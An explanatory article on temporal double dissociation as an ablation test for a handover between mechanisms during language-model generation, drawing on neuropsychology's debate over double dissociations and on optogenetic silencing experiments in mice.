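# Temporal double dissociation as a test for a handover between two mechanisms in language model generation

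## What is a temporal double dissociation?

A temporal double dissociation is a pattern of results in experiments on language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The pattern is evidence that a model relies on one internal mechanism up to some point in its output and on a different one after it. An experimenter tests for it by disabling each mechanism separately. Disabling the first must make the output worse only before that point, and disabling the second must make it worse only after. "Double dissociation" comes from neuropsychology, where it refers to a comparison between patients with damage to different parts of the brain. "Temporal" refers to the order in which a model writes its text.

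### How a model writes, and how to disable part of it

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each pass through the model yields a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each such round is called a generation step. During a pass in the standard design, the transformer, every token becomes a vector (a long list of numbers), and a stack of layers transforms these vectors, one layer after another (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026, *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*).

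Within a layer, attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a "query" for the current position and compares it with a "key" from every position so far. The better a key matches, the more weight the head puts on that position's "value", and the head's output is the weighted average of the values. In effect, a head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. Llama 2 7B, one of the 12 models in Yin and Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), has 1,024 heads across 32 layers.

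The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the system stores them in a cache instead of computing them again. At each new step, the model processes only the newest token, and its attention heads read the earlier keys and values from the cache.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the whole computation as a sum. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector at a position after the last layer equals the vector that went in, plus the outputs of all the attention heads, plus the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, which work on each position separately. This makes it easy to knock out a single component by changing its term in the sum and letting the rest of the pass run.

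Ablation disables a component by replacing its output with zero, an average, or its value on another input. Yin and Steinhardt used averages because a zero can push the model into states that never occur in ordinary use.

Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" broadly, for any organisation of activations or transformations that produces a behaviour. An ablation test needs something an experimenter can switch off, so it is more useful to define a mechanism narrowly, as a named set of components, such as attention heads, that together do one job.

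In a handover, the model switches at a given step from relying on mechanism A to relying on mechanism B. In a mixture, both mechanisms contribute at the same steps, in proportions that may stay fixed or drift. The difference matters to anyone modifying the model, because they could alter A and expect the text after the switch to stay the same under a handover, but not under a mixture.

### Why watching the activations is not enough

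A component can be active without the output depending on it. Recording how active A and B are at every step and checking whether the curves cross is therefore an easy but unreliable way to look for a handover.

The standard example is induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Researchers identify them by their attention pattern on repeated random sequences, and many took them to be the main driver of a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. Yin and Steinhardt ablated them while sparing the top 2% of "function-vector heads", which carry a compact encoding of the task. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy on tasks taught by ten examples about as little as ablating random heads did. Induction heads did matter for another score, the drop in prediction error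 between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. So whether a component counts as used depends on what the experimenter measures, and can't be determined by recording its activity.

Finding information in a model's internal vectors also doesn't show that the model uses it. Researchers often look for such information by training a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict some property from the vectors. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but it may be left over from earlier processing and play no part in later steps. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where a model had output the wrong answer, a probe on the final layer recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate of chance.

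Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two kinds of evidence by giving models the first line of a rhyming couplet and testing where they represent the coming rhyme. In Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could predict the rhyme from the model's state at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced that state, in all layers, with the state from a prompt with a different rhyme, the completion switched to the new rhyme in only 1% of samples for Qwen and 2% for Llama. The same replacement at the rhyme word itself switched the rhyme in 76% and 75% of samples. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, but the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

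Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a less lopsided result in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They took a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, split the model's activations into many small features, and ablated them in groups while the model answered "True" or "False" to factual statements. Ablating sixteen features that weighed heavily in the probe and also strongly influenced the model's answer flipped that answer on 13% of statements. Ablating an equal number that weighed heavily only in the probe flipped it on 6%, and ablating random ones flipped it on 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap between the first two groups shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. The probe-only features therefore had some effect on the answer, but were a poor guide to what it depended on.

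Testing for a handover requires intervening on the model, because recordings of its activity can't establish whether one occurred. Suppose the recordings show mechanism A becoming inactive at some step and B becoming active. A handover would produce those curves, but so would a mixture in which A still contributes enough to matter, or a model whose output at those steps depends on neither mechanism. Recordings could also miss a real handover if A's heads kept attending to the same tokens while later layers stopped using the heads' output.

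### The ablation effect

To compare interventions at different steps, the experimenter needs a number for the harm. Pick a reference token for each step, for instance the token that the intact model wrote there. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to this token. The ablation effect of X at step t is the intact model's score minus the score with X ablated:

E(X, t) = log p(token t | text so far) − log p without X (token t | text so far)

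Both terms use the same preceding text, since otherwise the comparison would be between two different continuations. With natural logarithms, an effect of 0.69 means the ablation halved the token's probability, and 2.30 means it cut it to a tenth. Zero means no change, and a negative value means the model predicted the token better without X.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, computed essentially this quantity for two mechanisms at every position of a 4,096-token window, averaged over 10,000 web documents. Past the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads hurt early predictions more than removing induction heads did. The effect of removing function-vector heads then levelled off, while the effect of removing induction heads kept growing and eventually became larger in two of the three models. This crossing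 of causal effects is much better evidence for a handover than a crossing of activity would be, but it is still a graded shift in an average over documents, with both kinds of head contributing throughout.

### The four cells

A handover at a candidate step predicts something sharper:

| | Before the candidate step | After the candidate step |
|---|---|---|
| A ablated | harm | no effect |
| B ablated | no effect | harm |

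In a temporal double dissociation, E(A, t) is well above zero before the step and near zero after it, while E(B, t) is near zero before the step and well above zero after it. The signature includes all four results. The two near-zero results are harder to establish than they look, because an experiment can only show that any effect is no larger than the noise, and because, as Barez and colleagues point out, output can survive the removal of something the model uses if a redundant pathway compensates.

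The following example is invented, including its numbers. A model reads a letter that mentions a club's motto, "brass herons vote on Tuesdays", and is asked to quote the motto and comment on it. It writes the five words, closes the quotation, and continues with "puzzles most new members". Suppose that mechanism A is a set of heads that copy text word for word, and mechanism B is a set of heads that carry meaning. The candidate step is the first word after the quotation. This example uses one token from each side, but a real test would average over many steps and prompts.

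| | "vote" (in the quotation) | "members" (own words) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | probability 0.90 | probability 0.40 |
| A ablated | 0.03, effect 3.40 | 0.39, effect 0.03 |
| B ablated | 0.88, effect 0.02 | 0.05, effect 2.08 |

This is a full temporal double dissociation because, in each column, one ablation does serious damage and the other does almost none. The difference between 3.40 and 2.08 matters little, since the two tokens were not equally predictable before the ablations.

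The motto is nonsense because a model might copy a sensible one by either mechanism. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports that real models have something like these two mechanisms. In Llama 2 7B, ablating the heads that copy token by token ruined the copying of nonsense, and the model tended to paraphrase whole sentences when asked to repeat them. Ablating the heads that copy meaning mostly harmed semantic tasks. Copying of ordinary English survived either ablation, because either route could do it. With a sensible motto, then, the "A ablated" cell under the quotation might well have been near zero, which would have hidden the handover.

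### Why one ablation leaves the question open

Ablating A alone can't show that another mechanism took over from it. The effects of ablating A are 3.40 during the quotation and 0.03 afterwards, so the model needs A only during the quotation. A second invented model has exactly the same results for A but no handover. In this model, ablating B cuts the probability of "vote" from 0.90 to 0.13, an effect of 1.93, and does the same damage to "members" as before. The second model therefore needs B from the start, including while it is using A, so B doesn't take over from A.

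Ablating only B has the opposite problem. An effect that rises from 0.02 to 2.08 shows that B became necessary, but not that A stopped being necessary. If ablating A still cuts the probability of "members" from 0.40 to 0.10, an effect of 1.39, the later text comes from a mixture of A and B.

A single result could also arise because the score is insensitive on one side of the step. Some tokens are so predictable from grammar alone that hardly any ablation will affect their scores. If the experimenter picked such tokens for the "after" side, ablating A would show no effect there, whatever A's role. The second ablation guards against this. Ablating B has a large effect on "members", which shows that the score can change at that token, so the lack of effect from ablating A is informative. Likewise, A's large effect on "vote" makes B's small effect there informative.

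### Steps, layers and training

A handover in this sense happens between one generation step and a later one. Researchers use similar words for two other changes of mechanism, and evidence for either is easy to mistake for evidence of a handover during generation.

One kind of handoff runs across layers within a single forward pass, between two fixed positions in the prompt. Ma and Rui found such a "representational handoff" in Gemma-3-27B, the only model they tested that used the rhyme information at the line break. In the early layers, swapping the state at the rhyme word changed the rhyme of the completion. Around layer 30 of 62, that swap stopped working and swapping the state at the line break began to work, succeeding in 63% of samples at layer 33. They traced most of the effect to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. A model could repeat this kind of handoff at every generation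 step and still depend on the same heads from its first token to its last.

The other change happens during training. Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through successive saved versions of a model and found that many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, with their induction scores falling as the new function emerged. They never saw the reverse. Kapl and colleagues built one of their models by duplicating its layers partway through training, and traced its twelve strongest induction heads back to four earlier heads. These studies measure time in updates to the model's weights. The weights do not change during ordinary generation, so if a model switches mechanisms in the middle of a text, the cause has to lie in the text itself and in what the cache holds, or in chance if the system picks tokens at random.

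Of the three, change across generation steps is probably the hardest to study with the usual tools. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for tracing a model's circuits explain the choice of a single token, and that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains difficult to isolate.

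## What does a double dissociation prove about the brain?

Neuropsychologists can't ablate parts of a person's brain at will, so they depend on damage from strokes, wounds and operations. They have argued since the 1950s about what comparisons between patients prove. Much of the argument applies to any system that researchers study by damaging it, and a good deal of it has been about small neural networks.

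### Teuber's repair

Damage to both temporal lobes makes it hard to tell things apart by sight. In a 1955 review, the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber asked whether this means the temporal lobes do something specifically visual. The natural check is to test touch as well. If someone with temporal damage does badly by sight and well by touch, the result is a single dissociation, meaning that the damage harms one performance and spares another.

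Teuber thought this was too weak. The philosopher Martin Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, explains why with Karl Lashley's experiments on rats, which Teuber had studied closely. Rats that lost more than 15% of their cortex, from any region, had serious trouble running a complex maze they had learned, but rats could still run a simpler one after losing as much as 50%. The hard maze may just need more cortex, so it would be odd to conclude that rats have separate brain systems for hard and easy mazes. Similarly, touch might survive temporal lobe damage only because the visual task is more vulnerable.

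Teuber's solution was to also look for the opposite case, a patient with damage elsewhere in the brain who is poor at touch but normal at sight. If sight were merely more fragile than touch, damage that impaired touch would impair sight too. He called this pair of results a double dissociation and wrote that it was what one needed for "conclusive proof".

Cognitive neuropsychology, which uses brain injuries to work out the components of the mind rather than to map the brain, later dropped the requirement that the two patients have damage in different places. In one of its early pairs, patient HM could no longer commit new events to long-term memory after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, though he could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. Patient KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new pairs of words normally.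 Theories of the time held that everything entering long-term memory passed through short-term memory first, which fitted HM but not KF. When Elizabeth Warrington first suggested to the psychologist Tim Shallice that KF had this pattern, he told her it was theoretically impossible.

### Two ways to lose reading

Reading aloud is the case that researchers have worked out in most detail. A reader can recognise a whole word and recall its pronunciation, or can work out the sound from the letters by rule. Either method works for "mint". Only recall works for "pint", because the rules would make it rhyme with "mint". Only the rules work for an invented word such as "slint", since there is no pronunciation to recall. On the dual-route model, the mind has a separate route for each method. The model predicts four results:

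| | "pint" (irregular word) | "slint" (invented word) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall route damaged | wrong, rhymes with "mint" | correct |
| Rule route damaged | correct | wrong |

Both kinds of patient exist. People with surface dyslexia read regular and invented words well but mispronounce irregular ones by applying the usual pronunciation rules to them. People with phonological dyslexia read real words well, whether regular or irregular, but read invented ones badly. A difference in difficulty can't explain both disorders, because irregular words would have to be both harder and easier than invented ones. If only surface dyslexia existed, the explanation might be that irregular words are harder to read.

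Even so, the two disorders don't establish that each kind of word has its own route. In a rival account, the triangle model, one pathway runs directly from spelling to sound and another goes through meaning. The direct pathway can handle every kind of word. David Plaut and colleagues trained a network version of it on 2,998 one-syllable words, and it pronounced all of them correctly and read invented words about as well as healthy adults do. But in a system with both pathways, the one through meaning helps with irregular words, so the direct pathway doesn't learn all of them. Damage to the meaning pathway then causes errors on the irregular words that the direct pathway hasn't learned, which produces surface dyslexia, while damage to the direct pathway produces phonological dyslexia. The model therefore produces a double dissociation even though the direct pathway serves both irregular and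 invented words.

Max Coltheart, the leading defender of the dual-route model, objects that some patients have lost much of their knowledge of word meanings and still read irregular words normally. Plaut and colleagues answer that even before an injury, people differ in how much they rely on meaning to read. Coltheart calls this answer circular, and he has a point, since there may be no independent evidence of how a patient read before the injury.

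### How large a difference counts

Shallice graded dissociations in his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*. In a classical dissociation, the patient performs one task within the normal range and the other well below it. In a strong dissociation, both scores are below normal but one is far worse. A trend dissociation is weaker, with only a modest gap between the scores.

These grades require a definition of "normal", which depends on the healthy comparison group. For example, Biervoye, Meert and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the integrity of the cognitive processes involved in belief reasoning*, tested 124 healthy people on two tasks that involve working out what someone else believes. Scores on one task fell with age, so the researchers set separate cut-offs for each age group before classifying 21 patients.

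A cut-off alone can mislead. If the normal range ends two standard deviations below the average, a patient could score just inside it on one task and just outside it on the other, even though the two scores are almost equally far below average. John Crawford and colleagues therefore proposed also requiring a statistically significant difference between the patient's two scores. Their test compares this difference with the differences between healthy people's scores on the same two tasks.

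Two patients can meet this requirement in opposite directions and still have damage to one and the same system. Shallice showed how, and the following invented scores illustrate his argument:

| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Patient P (mild damage) | 95 | 70 |
| Patient Q (severe damage) | 10 | 30 |

Patient P is better at Task I than at Task II, and patient Q shows the reverse. But a single system would produce these scores if performance on Task I held up under mild damage and fell sharply under severe damage, while performance on Task II declined steadily. Shallice calls this a resource artefact, in which both tasks draw on the same resource and differ only in how their scores fall as it runs out. It can be recognised here because Q is worse than P at both tasks.

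To exclude this, we have to compare the patients down each column. P must score higher than Q at Task I, and Q must score higher than P at Task II. This pattern, called a crossover, matters more than whether either patient has a normal score. Warrington's patient CAV read 55% of abstract words aloud correctly and 36% of concrete ones, while patient PW, whom Karalyn Patterson and Anthony Marcel studied, read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Their scores cross, although neither patient was normal on either kind of word. The invented club motto example in the previous section also has a crossover, because it compares the two ablations at the same token, which matters when some output steps are harder than others.

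### The proof and its assumptions

There is a short proof that a single resource can't produce a crossover. Let r be the amount of the resource that an injury leaves, and let f(r) and g(r) be the resulting scores on Task I and Task II. Assume that having more of the resource never lowers either score. Now suppose that P beats Q at Task I:

f(r of P) > f(r of Q)

Then P must have more of the resource left, because with the same amount or less P couldn't have scored higher. But if P has more left, then

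g(r of P) ≥ g(r of Q)

so Q can't beat P at Task II.

The same reasoning works for any two measures and doesn't require brain injuries. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) applies it to measures of what people consciously see. If one measure rises across conditions while another falls, they can't both be increasing functions of a single source of conscious information.

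The proof depends on four assumptions. The first is monotonicity, which means that each score only ever moves in one direction as the resource grows. A weak version is enough. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a barometer whose needle may stick, or never move at all, as long as it doesn't systematically move the wrong way. This makes a crossover easier to defend than a single dissociation, which depends entirely on one score not changing, when the measure might only have failed to register a change. It also means that neither score has to be at zero or at its normal level.

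Second, the researcher must know whether each measure rises or falls as performance improves. Reaction times fall, for instance, so the researcher has to reverse their sign before comparing them with accuracy. Third, f and g must be the same for both patients, so the patients must have had similar minds before their injuries. Two ablations of one language model meet this condition automatically. Fourth, the proof is about true scores, so the differences between P and Q must be larger than the measurement noise.

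Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, built a network in which the assumption about direction fails. The network repeatedly computes

x(n+1) = λ · x(n) · (1 − x(n−1))

where λ is the strength of its feedback. Plotting each value against the one before it gives a spiral if λ is below 2 and a loop if λ is above 2. The network's two tasks are to draw a spiral, with λ at 1.95, and a loop, with λ at 2.05. Ganis and Chater spread the computation over large groups of units, so that no single unit has much influence, and worked out that damage mostly has the effect of multiplying λ by some factor. A 5% cut in feedback takes 2.05 down to about 1.95, and the network can then draw only spirals. Damage that falls mainly on inhibitory links can raise the feedback instead, and a 5% increase takes 1.95 up to about 2.05, which leaves only loops.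 A single quantity thus produces a double dissociation, because one task needs it to be high and the other needs it to be low.

### Reversed association and state-trace analysis

In 1988, the psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed looking for a pattern they called reversed association, which doesn't require knowing the direction of each measure. It takes at least three conditions. The two scores move in the same direction between some of them and in opposite directions between others.

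Suppose three patients score 20, 50 and 80 on one task, and 20, 60 and 40 on another. Both scores rise from the first patient to the second, but from the second to the third, one rises and the other falls. A single quantity can't produce this pattern if each score only rises or only falls as the quantity increases, because the two scores would then always move together or always move in opposite directions. The loop-and-spiral network wouldn't show this pattern under small changes in feedback, because its two scores never rise together.

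State-trace analysis turns this into a general method. The researcher plots one measure against the other, with one point per condition, regardless of what the conditions were. If a single quantity determines both measures, the points fall on one curve that always rises or always falls, apart from noise. If two or more quantities vary independently, the points usually won't fit any such curve. The conditions could be patients, stimuli or, in a language model, successive generation steps.

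Langsford, Stephens and colleagues (2019), in *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments*, used the method on a pattern that looks like a double dissociation. They asked people to rate some sentences for overall acceptability and others for whether they were grammatical. Sentences with a particular kind of agreement error were rated more leniently for acceptability than for grammar. Sentences with clauses nested inside clauses were rated somewhat more leniently for grammar, though their ratings were low on both scales. The state-trace test still couldn't reject a single underlying factor. As with P and Q, each sentence type was rated more leniently on a different measure, which isn't enough for a crossover.

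This doesn't prove there was only one factor. The test uses only the rank order of the scores and checks whether they depart from a single curve by more than noise would produce. When Langsford and colleagues ran it on simulated ratings with two factors, it tended to detect the second factor if the correlation between the two was below 0.9, but often missed it if the correlation was higher.

### Networks that dissociate without a module for each task

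A crossover rules out a single resource, but many kinds of system could still produce one. From the late 1970s, researchers damaged artificial neural networks to test whether a system could show a double dissociation without having a separate part, or module, for each task.

The best-known example is the network in Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), which reads words by way of their meaning. For every word, connections running forward from the spelling produce a rough version of the meaning, and a loop of "clean-up" connections then refines it. Concrete words benefit more from the clean-up loop than abstract words because they have more features of meaning. Removing 20% of the forward connections between the spelling units and the next layer severely impaired the reading of abstract words but largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning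 units to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. The network has no separate modules for abstract and concrete words, though a neuropsychologist might well have inferred them from two patients with these impairments.

In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan produced a clear crossover in a single network that forms the past tense of verbs. Without any damage, the network got every verb right. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it learned 75% of regular verbs and 22% of irregular ones. In another version, they left the connections alone but hid the regular ending ("-ed") 60% of the time during training, to imitate a child who can't hear it reliably. That version learned 38% of regular verbs and 97% of irregular ones. The two faults are different in kind, so the result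 doesn't conflict with the proof, which covers only varying amounts of one thing.

Chance can also produce a double dissociation. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), Juola and Plunkett damaged a network with a single route and argued that its apparent double dissociations were just the two tails of a bell curve. If enough copies of the network are damaged at random, a few will happen to be much worse at one task and a few much worse at the other.

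Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow later measured how rare such copies are. They trained a single-route network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. They counted a task as intact if the copy kept at least 95% of the original performance, and as impaired if it kept no more than 50%. 126 copies were impaired on irregular verbs but intact on regular ones. Only one copy had the opposite pattern, which completed the double dissociation. Plunkett and Bandelow warn that chance results of this kind are much more likely when the test has few items.

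Chance isn't the only problem with small networks. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained one with 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs to copy strings of eight binary digits. The exception was that if the first four digits were all the same, the network had to flip the last three. This gave 224 strings that followed the rule and 32 exceptions. They then removed single units and single links:

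| Removed | Errors on rule strings | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Another hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One link from input to hidden unit | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Another such link | 41.5% | 0.0% |

These results form a crossover pattern, but Bullinaria and Chater didn't think they refuted the usual inference. Although the network had twice as many hidden units as the task required, losing any one of a few critical units could wreck performance. None of those units performed an identifiable function on its own. Shallice had already argued that a convincing counterexample would need a network in which each unit has little influence, and damage that wasn't selected in some complicated way to produce the desired result.

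### Does size make the problem go away?

In a 1995 follow-up, Bullinaria and Chater found that as they made the networks larger and the processing more distributed, the double dissociations disappeared and only single dissociations remained. This fits the proof. When thousands of units each contribute a little, random lesions of the same size have similar effects, so only the amount of damage matters. The amount of network left then acts as a single resource, and the more fragile task always fails first. In the 1993 network, shrinking all the weights together had already produced a single dissociation, with errors on 96.9% of exceptions and on none of the rule strings.

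So chance double dissociations like those Juola and Plunkett found are probably not much of a problem in large systems, at least when the damage is random and the tests are long. They are more of a concern when researchers can choose which parts to remove, as with a language model, because they could search until they found a pair of lesions that produced a double dissociation.

Plaut's network is different because its lesions hit two sets of connections that do different jobs. One could argue that the double dissociation correctly showed two parts, and that only the labels "abstract" and "concrete" were wrong. But Malharin and Magnuson (2023), in *Double dissociations emerge in a “flat” attractor network*, point out that random damage to either of Plaut's pathways could cause either deficit. They also built a simpler network, with one layer of units for sound and one for meaning, and removed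 between 10% and 80% of the connections between them. Double dissociations appeared at every level of damage. This result is hard to weigh because they describe it only in a conference abstract that gives no rates, and the network knew just 80 words, 20 of them abstract.

In a large network, random lesions can also fail to reveal modules that exist. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network with one module of 100 units for long multiplication, another for long division, and 200 shared units. A large random lesion would almost never destroy one module and spare the other, so the network could have modules and still show no dissociation. Dissociations may be easier to find in the brain, because neurons with a common function tend to sit close together and a single injury can destroy them all.

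### Evidence instead of proof

Davies responds to the counterexamples by arguing that nobody should expect a double dissociation to prove that separate modules exist, because no set of observations in science logically entails the theory that explains it. A double dissociation supports separate modules if they are the best available explanation. In his view, the networks were useful because they gave researchers more explanations to compare. Bullinaria and Chater similarly conclude that a double dissociation has no special status among the data a theory must explain.

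Davies also doubts that neuropsychologists ever believed otherwise. That seems a little generous, given Teuber's phrase "conclusive proof". But Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out as early as 1968 that the inference isn't logically sufficient.

How much a double dissociation supports two systems over one depends on how likely it would be under each. By Bayes' theorem,

odds after = odds before × (probability of the result with two systems ÷ probability with one)

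Davies uses Plunkett and Bandelow's counts to estimate that two randomly chosen damaged copies of their single-route network have about a 1.3 in a million chance of forming a double dissociation. A double dissociation would favour two routes as long as a two-route network produced one more often than that. Nobody had measured how often a two-route network does so, so the strength of this evidence is unknown. The difference in how often the two deficits occur is also evidence. Plunkett and Bandelow note that a single route predicts that one deficit will be much more common than the other, as in their ratio of 126 to 1, while a modular account makes no such prediction.

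Davies uses a made-up brain with only two locations to show how Teuber's abandoned requirement could help. If one system does both tasks, he sets the probability of a double dissociation between two patients at 0.001. If there are two systems, he assumes an even chance that both spread over the whole brain or that each has its own location. If they are spread out, the probability is again 0.001. If they have separate locations, it is 0.1 when the patients have damage in different places and zero when the damage is in the same place. The average probability for two systems is 0.0255, so observing a double dissociation multiplies the odds of two systems by 25.5. If the researcher also knows the damage was in different places, the factor rises to 50.5. Even then, someone who started out thinking a single system 100 times more likely would still favour it by about 2 to 1.

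### What survives

If a crossover is too large to be noise and the direction of each measure is known, it rules out every explanation in which the two patients differ only in how much of one resource they have left. None of the counterexamples here changes that. The crossover is also fair evidence that the damage affected parts with different roles, but it can't show how separate those parts are or what they are for.

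Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, gives an example from digestion. One person can eat peanuts but is allergic to prawns, and another can eat prawns but is allergic to peanuts. This is a clean double dissociation, but the same digestive system digests both foods, apart from some small chemical difference.

A double dissociation can appear even when both tasks normally use the same parts equally. Chater imagines a person who uses their legs and right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. If their right hand is injured, they can still pick fruit with the left, but they can't write. If their legs are injured, they can write sitting down, but they can't reach the fruit. The double dissociation comes entirely from which task can be done another way after each injury.

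## How have neuroscientists tested when a brain area is needed?

A stroke or an operation destroys brain tissue permanently, so the damage is present throughout every test the patient takes. Suppose a patient looks at a pattern, waits a few seconds and then has to press a button if it was the right one. If they fail, they may have been unable to see the pattern, to keep their decision in mind or to press the button. A double dissociation between two patients can separate two tasks but not the stages of one task. To separate the stages, researchers have to switch an area off for only part of a trial.

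### Switching off a patch of cortex

Drugs and cooling can temporarily disable brain tissue, but Goard, Pho and colleagues (2016), in *Distinct roles of visual, parietal, and frontal motor cortices*, point out that both act too slowly to target one stage of a trial. They used optogenetic silencing, which is fast enough, in mice whose inhibitory neurons carry a light-sensitive channel. Blue light on the cortex makes these neurons fire, which silences nearby excitatory neurons. Goard and colleagues recorded from ten excitatory neurons, and all ten stopped firing while the light was on.

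The experimenter turns the light on in randomly chosen trials and compares them with the other trials of the same session. Each mouse is compared with itself, which avoids the assumption, needed when comparing two patients, that their minds were similar before their injuries.

The silencing is imprecise in both space and time. Lohse, Gauld and colleagues (2026), in *Open source laser-scanning photostimulation for neuroscience with Zapit*, describe a system that steers a laser across a mouse's skull. At powers strong enough to change behaviour, the light silenced cortex within a radius of about 1 mm. Neurons also tended to fire more than usual in the half second after the light went off, which is why researchers dim it gradually. Goard and colleagues found that some neurons instead took several hundred milliseconds to return to their normal rate. A mouse might also react to seeing the laser,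 so Lohse and colleagues recommend flashing a lamp of the same colour above the animal on every trial.

### Looking, waiting and responding

Goard and colleagues trained mice to lick a spout after one striped pattern and not after another. The pattern drifted across a screen for two seconds, and the spout came within reach after a delay of up to six seconds. In some trials they silenced one of three areas, on both sides of the brain, for two seconds during the stimulus, the delay or the response. They scored performance with d′, a measure of how well the mouse's licking distinguished the two patterns, on which zero is chance. The table gives d′ without and with the light, from four mice per area:

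| Area silenced | During the stimulus | During the delay | During the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex | 1.51 → 0.21 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Posterior parietal cortex | 1.81 → 0.27 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Frontal motor cortex | 1.37 → −0.05 | 1.60 → 0.32 | 1.60 → −0.06 |

Three of the four results fit a handover from visual cortex to frontal motor cortex when the pattern disappeared. The fourth doesn't fit, because silencing frontal motor cortex during the stimulus reduced performance to chance, when it should have had no effect. The mice stopped needing visual cortex after the stimulus, but they needed frontal motor cortex from the start, so this is a single dissociation.

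The two-second stimulus window may have been too long. A mouse probably needs less time to recognise a pattern, so it could have decided early and spent the rest of the window remembering its decision. Goard and colleagues therefore trained mice on a pattern that lasted only 250 milliseconds and silenced each area for that time. Silencing any one of the three areas still lowered d′ by about 1.1. But neurons can take longer than 250 milliseconds to recover, so frontal motor cortex may have been partly silent well after the pattern had gone. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the mice needed it during the stimulus or immediately afterwards.

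Some of the null results are also less secure than they look. Silencing visual cortex during the delay changed d′ by 0.47, over a third of the drop during the stimulus, but the estimate was too uncertain to be significant. The null result for parietal cortex during the delay is more convincing, because d′ changed by only 0.03. It is also more surprising, because Goard and colleagues could read the mouse's coming choice from parietal activity throughout the delay. As with the probes in language models, the behaviour didn't depend on the information that could be read from the activity.

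Frontal motor cortex controls licking, and silencing it during the response window stopped the mice from moving their tongues. When the light came on during the stimulus or the delay, the mice later licked as often as usual but no longer according to the pattern, so their errors were not just a failure to move.

Lohse and colleagues found a similar overlap in a touch task. Four mice felt vibrations on the whiskers of both sides for a second, waited another second and licked towards the side with the stronger vibration. They were right on 89% of trials without the laser. Of the 17 pairs of sites tested, only two affected accuracy when silenced during the stimulus. These were barrel cortex, which receives touch signals from the whiskers, and anterolateral motor cortex, which helps to plan tongue movements. Anterolateral motor cortex also mattered most during the delay, when silencing it had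 particularly strong effects on both accuracy and reaction time.

### The closest case

Ghaderi, Crochet and Petersen (2026), in *Contextual gating of whisker-evoked responses by frontal cortex supports flexible decision making*, came nearer to the full pattern. Their mice heard a tone, and a second later the experimenters briefly moved one whisker. Licking earned water only if the tone had been the "go" tone, so the mouse had to remember the tone until the whisker moved. The researchers silenced six areas, one per session, around the tone, in the delay or around the whisker movement. The figures are reductions in the probability of licking on rewarded trials:

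| Area silenced | Tone | Delay | Whisker movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory cortex | 39% | not significant | 13% |
| Primary whisker touch cortex | 19% | 16% | 38% |
| Secondary whisker touch cortex | 26% | not significant | 35% |
| Secondary whisker motor cortex | 33% | 45% | 48% |
| Anterolateral motor cortex | 8%, not significant | 32% | 52% |
| Forepaw touch cortex | not significant | not significant | not significant |

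In the first two windows, the tone and the delay, silencing auditory cortex impaired performance only during the tone, while silencing anterolateral motor cortex impaired it only during the delay. These four results, one for each area in each window, fit the pattern of a handover.

The mice seem to have stopped depending on auditory cortex and begun to depend on anterolateral motor cortex, but the rest of the table complicates this. Auditory cortex mattered again when the whisker moved, though much less than at the tone, and secondary whisker motor cortex was necessary in all three windows.

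The table also shows why it is worth testing every area in every window, even combinations that seem pointless. If the researchers had silenced auditory cortex only at the tone and secondary whisker motor cortex only in the delay, because that was where they expected each to matter, they would have found reductions of 39% and 45% and might have inferred a handover between the two. But silencing the motor area at the tone also produced a 33% reduction, which suggests that its role was not limited to the delay.

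The near-zero result for anterolateral motor cortex at the tone (8%) needs some caution, because Ghaderi and colleagues silenced only the left hemisphere. Earlier work that Goard and colleagues cite found that silencing both sides instead of one can make a crucial difference, so the 8% might have been larger with both sides off. It was still reliably smaller than the 33% for secondary whisker motor cortex, which is only about 1 mm away. Ghaderi and colleagues tested that difference directly, instead of relying on one result being significant and the other not.

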